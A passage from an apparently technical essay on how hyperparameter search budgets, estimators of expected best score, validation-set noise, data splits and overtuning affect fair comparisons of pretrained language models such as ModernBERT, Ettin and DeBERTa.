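The estimate is too low on average. Using i/B in place of F amounts to drawing n scores from the list with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice. In the example with n = 2, this happens a fifth of the time, and the "best of two" is then just a single trial. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, set this estimator beside an unbiased one that Tang and colleagues had introduced in 2020. The unbiased version draws without replacement. Writing C(i, n) for the number of ways to choose n items out of i, it is

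U(n) = Σ v(i) · [C(i, n) − C(i−1, n)] / C(B, n)

For five scores and n = 2, there are ten possible pairs. The lowest score is the best of none of them, and the others are the best of one, two, three and four pairs. For A this gives (82 × 1 + 85 × 2 + 88 × 3 + 90 × 4) / 10 = 87.6, and for B it gives 86.3. The complete curves are:

| Trials | A, with replacement | B, with replacement | A, unbiased | B, unbiased |
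|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.00 | 85.60 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 87.08 | 86.16 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| 3 | 88.12 | 86.42 | 88.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 88.71 | 86.56 | 89.6 | 86.8 |
| 5 | 89.08 | 86.66 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

An unbiased estimator can be less accurate than a biased one. Dodge and colleagues simulated searches of 30 trials from a known distribution of scores, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. The unbiased estimator varied most between simulated searches, and the 2019 estimator had a lower average squared error. A third estimator, which they introduced, varied least but had the largest bias.

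Dodge and colleagues then checked how often each estimator picks the wrong model. They ran 100 random trials for each of two text classifiers, a small neural network and a simpler linear model, and the network had the higher expected score at every budget. From these results they repeatedly drew smaller searches of 15 to 30 trials and compared the two models at the full size of each smaller search. The unbiased estimator wrongly put the linear model ahead more often than the other two did, and they recommend the 2019 estimator.

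This test put the unbiased estimator at a disadvantage because, when n equals B, the estimator is the highest score in the search, as the last row of the table shows, and that score depends heavily on luck. The result is therefore good evidence against the common practice of comparing only the best score from each search. It is weaker evidence about budgets well below B, where the unbiased estimator averages over many subsets.

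The bias may also differ between models. In the last row of the table, drawing with replacement lowers A's result by 0.92 and B's by 0.34, because A's scores are more spread out. At large n, the recommended estimator therefore tends to lower the result more for the model that is more sensitive to its settings. Dodge and colleagues found that all three estimators gave very similar curves with 100 trials, so the choice of estimator matters little when more trials are run than the largest budget of interest.

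### Confidence bands

Both formulas give a single curve, with no indication of how much it might have differed with other random configurations. Lourie and colleagues showed this in their 2023 paper with two older kinds of neural network, an MLP and an LSTM, that sorted news articles by topic. In 25 random trials of each, the LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 trials by the 2019 estimator and after 13 by the unbiased one. They then took another 25 trials of each from the same pool of results, and the LSTM never overtook the MLP by either formula. The choice of estimator mattered much less than which trials happened to be drawn, and the curves would not have shown a researcher that the data were insufficient.

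A common remedy is the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and measures how much the estimate varies. It works poorly here because the expected best score depends mainly on the top few results, and resampling cannot produce a score better than the best one observed. In simulations with 50 trials, nominal 95% bootstrap bands contained the true curve close to 95% of the time at small budgets but far less often at larger ones.

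Lourie and colleagues instead start from F, the cumulative distribution of a single trial's score. If scores vary continuously, the value of F at the i-th lowest of B scores follows a Beta(i, B + 1 − i) distribution, whatever the model or task. For example, the best of 48 random trials has an 80% chance of lying between the 95.3rd and 99.8th percentiles of all the scores that the search could produce. The method uses such intervals to build limits on F that hold at every score simultaneously with the chosen confidence.

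The limits on F also give a band for the tuning curve. The best of k trials is v or less with probability F(v)ᵏ, so the median best score is the v at which F(v)ᵏ = 0.5, or F(v) = 0.5^(1/k). For ten trials, this is the 93rd percentile of single-trial scores. The band's edges are the scores at which the upper and lower limits of F reach that level. Lourie and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because it has a simple meaning (half of all searches do better and half do worse) and its bands are narrower. They tested the method on simulated scores based on 1,024 real runs each of DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3, and the bands contained the true curve as often as they should.

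For comparing two models, they tentatively suggest this rule of thumb, which has to hold over a substantial part of the curve:

- The evidence is weak if one model's band excludes the other's estimated curve.
- It is fair if each band excludes the other model's curve.
- It is strong if the bands do not overlap.

A researcher needs about 6.25 × k trials for the bands to give an informative upper limit, at 80% confidence, for budgets of up to k trials, so 48 trials are enough for budgets of up to about eight. For larger budgets, the data cannot rule out that a longer search would find something much better. The comparison of DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3 in the first section used 48 trials for each model, so the evidence that DeBERTaV3 is better is strong for small budgets, but for larger ones it rests more on the estimated curves than on the bands.

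### Extrapolating beyond the trials already run

The 2023 bands assume almost nothing about the scores, so they soon become uninformative. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues improved on them by assuming a shape for the loss surface near the best configuration. They argue that the average loss there rises roughly with the square of the distance from the best configuration. The configurations whose loss is within ε of the best then fill an ellipsoid with a width proportional to √ε. If d dimensions affect the loss, the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and so is the probability that a random trial lands inside it.

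They call d the effective number of hyperparameters. It can be lower than the number of hyperparameters searched, because some hardly affect the score and others work only in combination. It determines how fast random search improves. Leaving aside the noise from random seeds, halving the remaining distance to the highest attainable score takes about 2^(d/2) times as many trials, which is twice as many for d = 2, four times for d = 4 and eight times for d = 6. If two models have the same highest attainable score but different values of d, an equal number of trials therefore favours the model with the lower d.

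The full method also allows for seed noise (assumed to be normally distributed). It uses only the better scores, because the bowl shape does not hold far from the optimum. For DeBERTaV3 on MultiNLI, the shape held for the best 57% of the 1,024 configurations. That is a large share for a search space with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001, so the fitted curve describes nearly the whole search from the first few trials on.

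Lourie and colleagues drew 48 of the 1,024 results to imitate an ordinary comparison, and built both kinds of band at 80% confidence. The older bands became trivial after eight trials, while the fitted ones remained informative past all 48. In all three test cases, the fitted bands contained the true curve wherever the older ones did. The estimated curves themselves hardly improved, and if the 48 configurations were unrepresentative, both methods erred in the same direction. The researcher also has to judge by eye where the bowl shape begins, which leaves some room to choose a convenient answer. With about 50 trials per model, the fitted bands are still more useful, provided the researcher decides where the bowl begins before seeing which model that choice favours.

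### Grid search and automated search at equal time

Liu and Wang (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameter Optimization for Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, compared four ways to use a search budget: random search, grid search, ASHA, and ASHA combined with Bayesian optimization. ASHA stops unpromising trials early and uses the time for new ones. Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next configuration. Liu and Wang fine-tuned two pretrained models, Electra-base and RoBERTa-base, on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests.

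The grids came from the papers that introduced the two models. Electra's had three learning rates, and RoBERTa's had three learning rates and two batch sizes. The automated methods searched a wider space around each grid, which also included dropout, warm-up and weight decay, in the same amount of time as the grid search. For Electra, that was enough time for only three or four full trials.

With so little time, the automated methods often did worse than the grid. On RTE, a small task about whether one sentence follows from another, Electra scored 76.8 on the test data with the grid and between 74.1 and 75.6 with the automated methods. Quadrupling the time for random search raised its average validation score from 82.2 to 83.9 but lowered its test score from 75.6 to 74.6, which suggests that a longer search can overfit the validation data. Liu and Wang then gave the automated methods up to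 four times as long, narrowed the search space where they overfit, or did both. After these changes, at least one automated method beat the grid in seven of the 13 combinations of model and task.

The grid's advantage came partly from earlier work. As Liu and Wang point out, the developers of the two models may already have tuned these grids extensively, so the equal time covered only the last part of the search. Similarly, when a comparison gives an established model its recommended grid and a new model an untested one, the established model benefits from the trials behind the recommendation, even if both models get the same number of trials in the comparison.

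The search method can also affect comparisons between pretrained models, as it did on CoLA, a task about whether a sentence is grammatical. With the grids, RoBERTa led Electra on the test data by 61.7 to 58.5. With random search, Electra led by 63.0 to 59.1, and it also led with the other two methods. This is limited evidence because it comes from one task, and Electra was ahead on the validation data with every method. Each model had the same search time across methods, but the two models had different amounts of time. RoBERTa's grid took 1,200 seconds and Electra's took 420, mainly because RoBERTa trained for ten epochs and Electra for three.

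### Unequal budgets in two published comparisons

Researchers who introduce a new model often tune it themselves and copy the older models' scores from earlier publications. Card and colleagues give a rule for such cases. If the model with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, because more trials should only increase its lead. If the model with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the model, the budget or both.

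Applying the rule requires knowing the budgets, which papers often leave out. In a random sample of 50 papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2018, Card and colleagues found that 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. A tuning curve can give a rough estimate of a missing budget. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, Card and colleagues needed 55 random trials, or 18 days on one graphics card, before the expected best score matched the published one. The original developers may have needed fewer, since they probably knew which hyperparameter values to try.

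ModernBERT, a successor to BERT for classification and search, is a more recent example. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) tuned it separately on each of eight GLUE tasks. They used four learning rates, four values of weight decay and three numbers of epochs, which makes 48 configurations per task, or 384 in total. The older models' scores came from six other papers. One of these models, RoBERTa, has a recommended grid of only six configurations, according to Liu and Wang. If RoBERTa's developers used that grid for their published scores, ModernBERT had eight times as many trials.

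The exception was GTE-en-MLM, another recent model. Its developers had not mentioned a hyperparameter search, so Warner and colleagues first gave it the same 48 configurations as ModernBERT. The results were inconsistent, so they used the published scores instead to avoid understating the model's performance. As a result, none of the GLUE scores for older models came from ModernBERT's search procedure. By the rule above, ModernBERT's lead over most of them, including its narrow lead over DeBERTaV3 at the base size, could be partly due to its search budget.

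In the same paper, Warner and colleagues treated the models equally on retrieval, the task of finding documents that match a query. They trained every model with the same six learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and chose the best for each. The best rate was at one end of this range in six of 22 cases, including two of ModernBERT's four, so some models might have done better with a wider range.

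In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) introduced the Ettin models, which follow ModernBERT's training recipe with public data. On GLUE they widened the search to five learning rates, four values of weight decay, two batch sizes and four numbers of epochs, or 160 configurations per task. They say they ran this search for each model. However, their GLUE scores for BERT and ModernBERT match those in Warner and colleagues' paper to the last decimal, in both sizes and on every task. A new search with more than three times as many configurations would almost certainly have changed some of the scores, so they were probably copied.

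Weller and colleagues argue that the wider range of learning rates makes no difference to BERT and ModernBERT, because the best rates for these models were lower than the ones added. This is not convincing for ModernBERT. On four of the eight tasks, the base model did best at 0.00008, the highest rate that Warner and colleagues had tried, so the added rate of 0.0001 might have been better still. The argument also doesn't cover the additional batch sizes and numbers of epochs. On three tasks, ModernBERT-base did best with ten epochs, the maximum in its search, while Ettin could train for up to twelve.

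Ettin's average GLUE score was higher than ModernBERT's at both the base size (88.9 to 88.4) and the large size (90.8 to 90.4). A larger search could produce a gap of this size. If the scores of different configurations were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the expected best of 160 would be about 0.4 points higher than the expected best of 48. This estimate is rough, because real scores from a grid are not distributed so neatly and nobody has published the spread for these models. It is still enough to show that the GLUE results do not establish that Ettin is better than ModernBERT. Part of any gain from a larger search is also luck rather than better settings, as a later section explains.

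For retrieval, Weller and colleagues could not exactly reproduce ModernBERT's published results, so they wrote a new training program and ran the older models again with it. ModernBERT-base's score rose from 56.4 to 75.9 on a test of matching code to descriptions. If they had copied the old score and used the new program only for Ettin, which scored 76.3, the gap between the two models would have been 19.9 points instead of 0.4.

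| Comparison | Search for the new model | Scores of the older models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT on GLUE | 48 configurations per task | Copied from six papers |
| ModernBERT on retrieval | Six learning rates | Rerun with the same six rates |
| Ettin on GLUE | 160 configurations per task | BERT and ModernBERT probably copied |
| Ettin on retrieval | Four learning rates | Rerun with a new program |

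The compute required makes it hard to rerun every model. Weller and colleagues also started the GLUE search for DeBERTa-v2-XXL, which has more than 1.5 billion parameters, but gave up after over 300 GPU hours with scores for only three of the eight tasks. On retrieval, training failed for DeBERTa-v2 at all four learning rates, and they got it to work only with a much lower rate and a longer warm-up. If this model had received only as many trials as the others, it would have had no usable retrieval score, even though its best results were close to those of the largest Ettin model.

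## The data used for tuning

Each trial in a search scores a configuration on the validation set, and the search picks the configuration with the best score. These scores must rank the configurations correctly for every model in the comparison, but they do not have to be accurate in themselves. If every configuration scores three points higher on the validation set than on new data, the search still picks the right one.

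Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, wrote this requirement as an inequality. Let A be a configuration's true accuracy, and B the error that comes from the particular examples in the validation set. The order of two configurations a and b is certain to be right if

|A(a) − A(b)| > |B(a) − B(b)|

Noise in the validation scores can easily reverse the ranking of two nearly equal configurations, but choosing the worse one then lowers the result only slightly. The loss is larger when a model is sensitive to its settings. In the invented example of the first section, model A scores 86 with every configuration, while a wrong choice can lower model B's score by six points. Noise can therefore lower B's result but not A's.

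### How noisy a validation score is

Accuracy is the share of n examples that a model gets right. If p is the chance of getting a random example right, each example adds a 1 or a 0 with variance p(1 − p). The average over n independent examples then has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The development set of RTE, one of the small GLUE tasks, has 277 examples. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3/277), or about 2.8 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to one point takes 2,100 examples.

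*Beyond IceBERT* (Einarsson, 2026), the comparison of Icelandic models mentioned earlier, used an even smaller set. For the Icelandic version of WinoGrande, a task with two possible answers per question, the development set had about 85 examples, and most models scored close to chance. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25/85), or about 5.4 points. WinoGrande was the only task for which Einarsson did not extend the range of learning rates when the best value lay at its edge, because a set of that size "cannot rank learning rates".

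The difference between two configurations is usually less noisy than these figures suggest, because both get the same examples. A hard example tends to lower both scores and an easy one to raise both, so much of the error cancels. Only the examples that one configuration gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If b is the share that only the first gets right and c the share that only the second gets right, the difference is b − c, and its standard deviation is

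√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose that two configurations both have a true accuracy of 70% on RTE and are compared on 277 examples. If their mistakes were unrelated, each would get 21% of the examples right that the other gets wrong, and the standard error of the difference in measured accuracy would be 3.9 points. If that share were 5% for each, the standard error would be 1.9 points. If one configuration were truly two points better, and exactly one of the two were right on 10% of the examples, the better one would score lower about 15% of the time on 277 examples and about 2% of the time on 1,000.

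These figures leave out seed noise, which affects each run separately and does not cancel. A search also compares many configurations, several of which may be almost equally good. In 30-trial searches on MRPC, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, Fregonara and colleagues used two separate sets of about 750 examples for each search. The same configuration scored best on both sets in only 12% of searches.

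### GLUE's withheld test labels

*GLUE* (2018) keeps its test labels private so that nobody can tune on them. To get a test score, researchers submit a model's predictions to the benchmark's website. This is manageable for one final model, but comparing eight models with ten retrains each would take 80 submissions.

Many researchers therefore use the development set, which has public labels, both to choose configurations and to report results. According to Fregonara and colleagues, RoBERTa's developers kept the version of each model that scored highest on the development set and reported its score on the same data. The practice continues in *EmbBERT* (2025), which introduces a model for devices with very little memory and openly uses the GLUE development set as its test set.

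The reported score is then too high on average, like the peak scores of Lee and colleagues, and a larger search budget can inflate it further. In the experiment described in the next section, the inflation rarely changed the order of the models as long as all of them had the same advantage. Researchers can also avoid the problem by dividing the public labels differently.

### Ways to separate tuning from testing

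The simplest remedy is to split the development set. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) used half of it for validation and half for testing on the small GLUE tasks, and used 1,000 validation examples on the large ones. *3-in-1* (2024) used a similar split but divided the set randomly for each seed. This approach keeps all the training data for training, but on RTE each half has only about 139 examples, which raises the noise of each score to 3.9 points.

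Researchers can instead take a validation set from the training data and keep the whole development set for testing. Halfon and colleagues took their validation data from the training data wherever a dataset had no official split. This leaves less data for training. For RTE, 500 validation examples are a fifth of the training data, but for MNLI, which has 392,000 training examples, removing even 2,000 would make no noticeable difference.

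A third option is to pool all the labelled data and divide them again. Fregonara and colleagues pooled RTE's 2,767 public examples and drew 2,767 times with replacement to get a training set. Each example had a chance of about 1/e, or 36.8%, of never being drawn. They split the examples that were never drawn into validation and test sets of about 509 each. Both sets are a reasonable size, but the training set has only about 1,750 different examples, and the results are not comparable with scores on the official development set.

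Cross-validation uses every labelled example for both training and validation. The researcher divides the training data into K equal folds, trains K times with a different fold left out each time, and averages the scores on the left-out folds. With five folds, a search of 50 configurations takes 250 training runs instead of 50.

For RTE at 70% accuracy, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Different training examples | Validation examples | Test examples | Noise of validation score | Runs per configuration |
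|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune and report on the development set | 2,490 | 277 | The same 277 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Halve the development set | 2,490 | 139 | 138 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Cut 500 examples from the training data | 1,990 | 500 | 277 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Pool and divide again | About 1,750 | 509 | 509 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 1,992 per run | 2,490 in total | 277 | 0.9 | 5 |

The figure for cross-validation is optimistic, because the five training sets overlap and their errors are not independent. For a task of this size, cutting the validation set from the training data is probably the best option. It lowers the noise without requiring more runs and leaves the official development set untouched. All models lose the same training examples, although this may reduce the performance of some more than others.

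### Very small datasets

A few dozen labelled examples are too few to divide into adequate training and validation sets. Researchers have often avoided this problem by tuning on a large validation set. *Improving generalization in large language models by learning prefix subspaces* (2023) criticises earlier work for using validation sets of 1,000 examples, which could be ten times the size of the training set, and instead divides the available examples 70/30.

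Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, called the use of a large validation set "tuned few-shot learning". In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only the small set of examples for both training and choosing hyperparameters. They tested how much this matters with ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning the pretrained model ALBERT. They searched 16 combinations of two hyperparameters, the length of training and the share of words hidden from the model in an auxiliary task. They had 32 labelled examples for each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and repeated the experiment with four different sets of 32.

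They chose among the combinations by cross-validation and by a related method based on minimum description length (MDL), in which each fold tests a model trained only on the folds before it. Neither method did better than picking a combination at random:

| How the combination was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worst of the 16 | 69.4 |
| Average of the 16 | 73.9 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
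| MDL | 73.4 |
| Best of the 16 | 77.2 |

This is unsurprising given the noise formula. At 75% accuracy, a score on 32 examples has a standard deviation of 7.7 points, more than twice the gap between the average combination and the best one. Perez and colleagues chose by loss rather than accuracy, so the formula is only a rough guide. The score for the best combination is somewhat too high because the same data was used to choose and score it, but this does not affect the comparison of cross-validation with a random choice.

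With cross-validation, ADAPET also fell below the published averages of two older methods, PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8). Perez and colleagues think validation data had given a false appearance of progress. Their evidence for this is weaker because they did not run PET and iPET under the same restrictions.

They recommend counting validation examples as part of the data a method uses. In some of their classification experiments, Halfon and colleagues trained on 100 examples but validated on 1,000. By this count, their tuned scores require 1,100 labelled examples, and someone with that many would do better to train on most of them. The large validation set is still useful for comparing Llama and Mistral, because it reduces the chance of choosing the wrong configuration for either model. But it does not show what either model would achieve for someone with only 100 labelled examples.

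### Six ways to split 64 examples

In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for the best way to split a small dataset. They fine-tuned DeBERTa with PET on seven SuperGLUE tasks, with 64 labelled examples per task and four runs per configuration. For each way of splitting the data, they measured the test score of the chosen configuration and the rank correlation between validation and test scores across configurations. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of scores ranked the configurations in the same order.

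The method they propose, Multi-Splits, randomly divides the data into training and validation sets several times, always in the same proportion, and averages the validation scores. They compared it with cross-validation, with a version of MDL, and with three other methods. Bagging draws the training set with replacement and validates on the examples left over. Random sampling draws the training and validation sets separately, so they can overlap. Model-informed splitting uses BERT to sort the examples into two dissimilar groups.

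| Method | Training examples per run | Validation examples per run | Average test score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 32 | 32 | 79.00 | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation | 48 | 16 | 78.72 | 0.44 |
| Bagging | 32, with repeats | About 39 | 77.62 | 0.67 |
| MDL | 44 on average | 8 | 77.00 | 0.37 |
| Random sampling | About 32 | About 32 | 76.89 | 0.61 |
| Model-informed | Varies | Varies | 75.44 | 0.57 |

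Cross-validation and MDL had more training data than Multi-Splits but did no better on the test data. Zheng and colleagues conclude that choosing the right configuration is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of training examples. But Multi-Splits scored only 0.28 points higher than cross-validation on the test data, and the scores on individual tasks mostly had standard deviations of one to five points. The difference in correlation is more convincing, but about two fifths of it comes from a single task, BoolQ.

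Multi-Splits also has a practical advantage, independent of these results. Because its splits are random, a researcher can add runs to reduce the noise without changing the size of the validation sets. In cross-validation, the number of folds fixes that size, so more runs mean smaller sets.

Zheng and colleagues then used Multi-Splits to compare several fine-tuning methods, and some of the published orderings changed. With ALBERT, the published scores on COPA, a task about cause and effect, were 89.0 for ADAPET and 87.0 for P-tuning, but the new scores were 81.8 and 85.3. On WiC, a task about word meanings, the published scores were 54.4 for ADAPET and 56.3 for P-tuning, but the new scores were 58.1 and 55.5. Both new differences are less than twice their standard error over four runs, so they show that the old orderings were unreliable, not that the reverse orderings are correct. The order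 of the two pretrained models was much more stable. DeBERTa had a higher average than ALBERT with every method, by 4.6 to 8.3 points for the five methods that used only labelled data.

Newer models outperform all the models in these two studies, but a score on 32 examples is as noisy as it was in 2021.

### Whether to train on the validation data afterwards

After the search, the validation examples could go back into the training set. If 500 examples were held out from RTE, this would give each model a quarter more training data. Zheng and colleagues do this only when they want the best model for use, retraining on all the labelled data with the chosen configuration. When comparing methods, they keep the validation examples out and report test scores for the models already trained on the separate splits.

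One argument against adding the data back is that it leaves no data for checking the new run. *VarIabiLity seLection of AstrophysIcal sources iN PTF (VILLAIN) II* (2023), a study that classifies stars and other objects of varying brightness, did not add the data back because the new model could by chance be worse without anyone knowing. Perez and colleagues, who retrained on all the data after each search, suspected that something like this had happened to them. In a preliminary test with larger training sets, cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 examples to beat an average configuration on two tasks, and on BoolQ it did not clearly do so even with 9,000. They suggest that keeping a model that had done well on a single validation set might have worked better.

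Many procedures also need the validation set during the final runs. Einarsson, for example, scored each run at the epoch that was best on the validation set. Without that set, researchers must fix the number of epochs in advance. The learning rate is less of a concern, because in Lee and colleagues' experiments the best rate changed only slowly with the size of the training set.

For a comparison, it is simpler to keep the validation set separate throughout than to add it to the training data after tuning. All the models will then score slightly lower than they could. If the extra data matter, every model should be trained on them, with the number of epochs chosen beforehand.

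### Leakage between splits

Even a large validation set can rank configurations wrongly if it shares examples with the training set. A model can answer a shared example from memory, so the scores favour configurations that memorise well, such as those with many epochs. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, random sampling would put about half of the validation examples in the training set as well. The average test score with random sampling was 2.1 points lower than with Multi-Splits, which used sets of similar size without overlap. Zheng and colleagues suggest memorisation as the cause, but did not test this separately.

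Exact copies are easy to remove before splitting, but near-copies and shared sources are harder to deal with. If sentences from one news article are in both sets, a model may learn to recognise the article's subject instead of the feature it is supposed to detect. The usual solution is to split by article, author or date, so that everything from one source goes into the same set.

Leakage into the test set is worse than leakage into the validation set. As *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out, a well-chosen test set will reveal bad decisions made during development through a poor final score, but nothing comparable reveals a flaw in the test set itself. Random splitting does not guarantee a good test set. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found, on a range of language tasks, that random splits consistently overestimate performance on new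 data, because new data differ from the old in ways that a random split does not reproduce. Averaging over many random splits reduces the noise but does not correct this overestimate.

Test examples may also have been in the models' pretraining data, and a new split can't remove them from it. Einarsson searched the pretraining corpus of the new Icelandic models for test sentences from IcePaHC, a collection of historical texts, and found 45% of those long enough to match. Leaving out the matching sentences lowered the parsing scores of all 30 models by between 0.4 and 1.1 points. Some of these models had different pretraining data, so the matching sentences may just have been easier. The problem was clearer with WinoGrande, because Ettin's pretraining data included 30,000 English WinoGrande questions with answers. The largest Icelandic model that started from Ettin's weights scored 78.7, against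 59.2 for the same design trained from scratch. Einarsson left the affected models out of the ranking for that task.

### The same splits for every model

The formula for the difference between two configurations also applies to two models. If both have an accuracy of 70% on 277 test examples, the noise of the difference is 3.9 points when each model has its own test set, and 1.9 points when they share one and disagree on a tenth of the examples. Sharing the training and validation sets also prevents one model from getting easier examples or more duplicates than another. Einarsson used the same test examples for all models and calculated the differences example by example.

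A fair comparison can use several random splits, as long as every model gets all of them. Fregonara and colleagues report drawing separate splits for each model and each run. This suited their experiment, which compared two ways of choosing a configuration for the same model, but it makes the differences between models noisier than necessary. It is safest to draw the splits once, before any training, and save the list of examples in each. If the program uses the training seed to draw them instead, changing the seed also changes the data, and two trials in the same search may get different validation examples.

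## Choosing the best configuration on validation scores

The best validation score in a search is usually higher than the winning configuration's accuracy on new data, even if the validation set shares no examples with the training set. This is because picking the highest score favours configurations whose scores are too high by chance.

### How far the best score is too high

Suppose that T configurations all have a true accuracy of 85%, and that their validation scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points. A single score is correct on average. The highest of the T scores is too high by an average of σ · m(T), where m(T) is the expected maximum of T independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

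m(T) = ∫ x · T · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(T−1) dx

φ is the density of the normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x. The product T · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(T−1) is the density of the maximum of T draws at x, because any of the T draws can be the maximum and the other T − 1 must fall below x.

| Trials | m(T) | Excess with independent errors | Excess with errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
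| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

If model A gets 30 trials and model B gets five, A's best score is too high by 3.06 points on average and B's by 1.74. Comparing these scores would put A ahead by 1.3 points, even though the models are equally good. A separate test set removes this gap because errors in the test scores had no influence on which configurations were chosen.

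The last column of the table allows for the fact that all configurations get the same validation examples, so their errors are partly shared. The shared part does not affect which configuration wins, and on average it does not raise the best score. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is

σ · √(1 − ρ) · m(T)

A correlation of 0.75 halves the excess, and the gap between 30 trials and five falls from 1.3 points to 0.7.

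Researchers rarely know ρ, but they can calculate the noise d of the difference between two configurations from the examples on which they disagree, as the previous section showed. The excess is then m(T) · d/√2. In the earlier RTE example, two configurations with 70% accuracy disagreed on a tenth of 277 examples, which gave a d of 1.9 points. With 30 equally good configurations that disagree this often, the best score would be 2.7 points too high, compared with 5.6 points if their errors were unrelated.

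Real configurations also differ in true accuracy, so the outcome depends less on luck. If the true accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ and the errors are independent, the best score is m(T) · √(σ² + τ²) above the average configuration's accuracy. A share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of this lead is luck, and the rest is real improvement. With σ and τ both at 1.5 points, the best of 30 trials leads by 4.3 points, half of which is luck. If τ is 3 points instead, the lead is 6.8 points and only a fifth is luck.

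The same split applies to the comparison of Ettin and ModernBERT, where trying 160 configurations instead of 48 might have raised the best score by 0.4 points. If half of the variance among the scores was noise, half of that gain would disappear on new data.

A calculation like this can show whether a gain on validation data is larger than chance would typically produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) applies one to programs that search for better prompts. One program scored nine candidate prompts on 100 questions. If all nine had been equally good, the best would typically have gained 2.6 points by chance. The actual gain was 1.3 points, which is weak evidence that the winning prompt was better than the original.

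### Checkpoints are extra draws

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Many researchers score several checkpoints of each run on the validation set and keep the best one, as Fahs and colleagues did after each epoch. The number of trials doesn't account for this second selection within each trial.

*Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026) scored five checkpoints per epoch in runs of two to five epochs. Each trial therefore produced 10 to 25 validation scores, and a search of 30 trials produced 300 to 750.

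These scores are strongly correlated, since neighbouring checkpoints give mostly the same answers. Suppose each run has ten equally good checkpoints whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, again with a noise of 1.5 points. Keeping the best checkpoint raises the score of an average run by 0.7 points. The best score among 30 such runs is about 3.7 points too high, compared with 3.1 if the researcher scores only the last checkpoint of each run.

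The number of checkpoints can also affect which configuration wins. If a program scores five checkpoints per epoch, a five-epoch run gets 25 chances at a lucky score and a two-epoch run gets ten, which gives the longer run an advantage of 0.2 points under the same assumptions. Scoring the same number of checkpoints in every run avoids this problem. The number should also be the same for every pretrained model.

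### Overtuning

An inflated score does not mean that the search chose badly. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate the two problems with definitions based on the incumbent, which is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Stated for accuracy rather than error, they are:

- **Meta-overfitting:** the incumbent's validation score minus its accuracy on new data.
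- **Overtuning:** the highest accuracy on new data of any incumbent so far, minus that of the current incumbent.
- **Relative overtuning:** overtuning divided by the largest improvement on new data that any incumbent had made over the first configuration.

An invented search of five trials shows the difference:

| Trial | Validation score | Accuracy on new data | Incumbent after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
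| 1 | 80 | 79 | Trial 1 |
| 2 | 83 | 82 | Trial 2 |
| 3 | 82 | 84 | Trial 2 |
| 4 | 84 | 81 | Trial 4 |
| 5 | 83 | 80 | Trial 4 |

After the second trial, the incumbent's score is one point too high, but there is no overtuning. At the end, the incumbent's score is three points too high, and overtuning is one point because the search replaced a configuration that had 82% accuracy with one that had 81%. Relative overtuning is 1/3 because the search had gained three points and then lost one. Trial 3 was the best on new data, but it does not count towards overtuning because it was never the incumbent. Schneider and colleagues use the term "test regret" for the gap between the final incumbent and the best configuration tried, which is also three points here.

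Scoring the chosen configuration on a separate test set removes the inflation from the reported result. Overtuning needs a different remedy, because the chosen configuration really is worse than one tried earlier in the search and will also score lower on the test set.

To see how common overtuning is, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of published search results, mostly from tabular data. They excluded roughly 38.5% of searches, in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration by at least 0.001 on the test data, because relative overtuning is unstable when the possible gain is close to zero. Among the rest, about 60% had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. In about 10%, relative overtuning was above 1, meaning the final choice was worse than the first configuration. The 10% figure may understate the problem, since some of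 the excluded searches may also have ended below their starting point.

One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of the searches and had severe cases in over 15%. In a closer analysis of 14,400 random searches, the odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times lowered the odds by 38% compared with a single validation set, but this takes 25 training runs per trial. The type of model mattered more, and a neural network had over three times the odds of a simple linear model. Two pretrained models could therefore lose different amounts of performance to overtuning even with the same validation set and number of trials.

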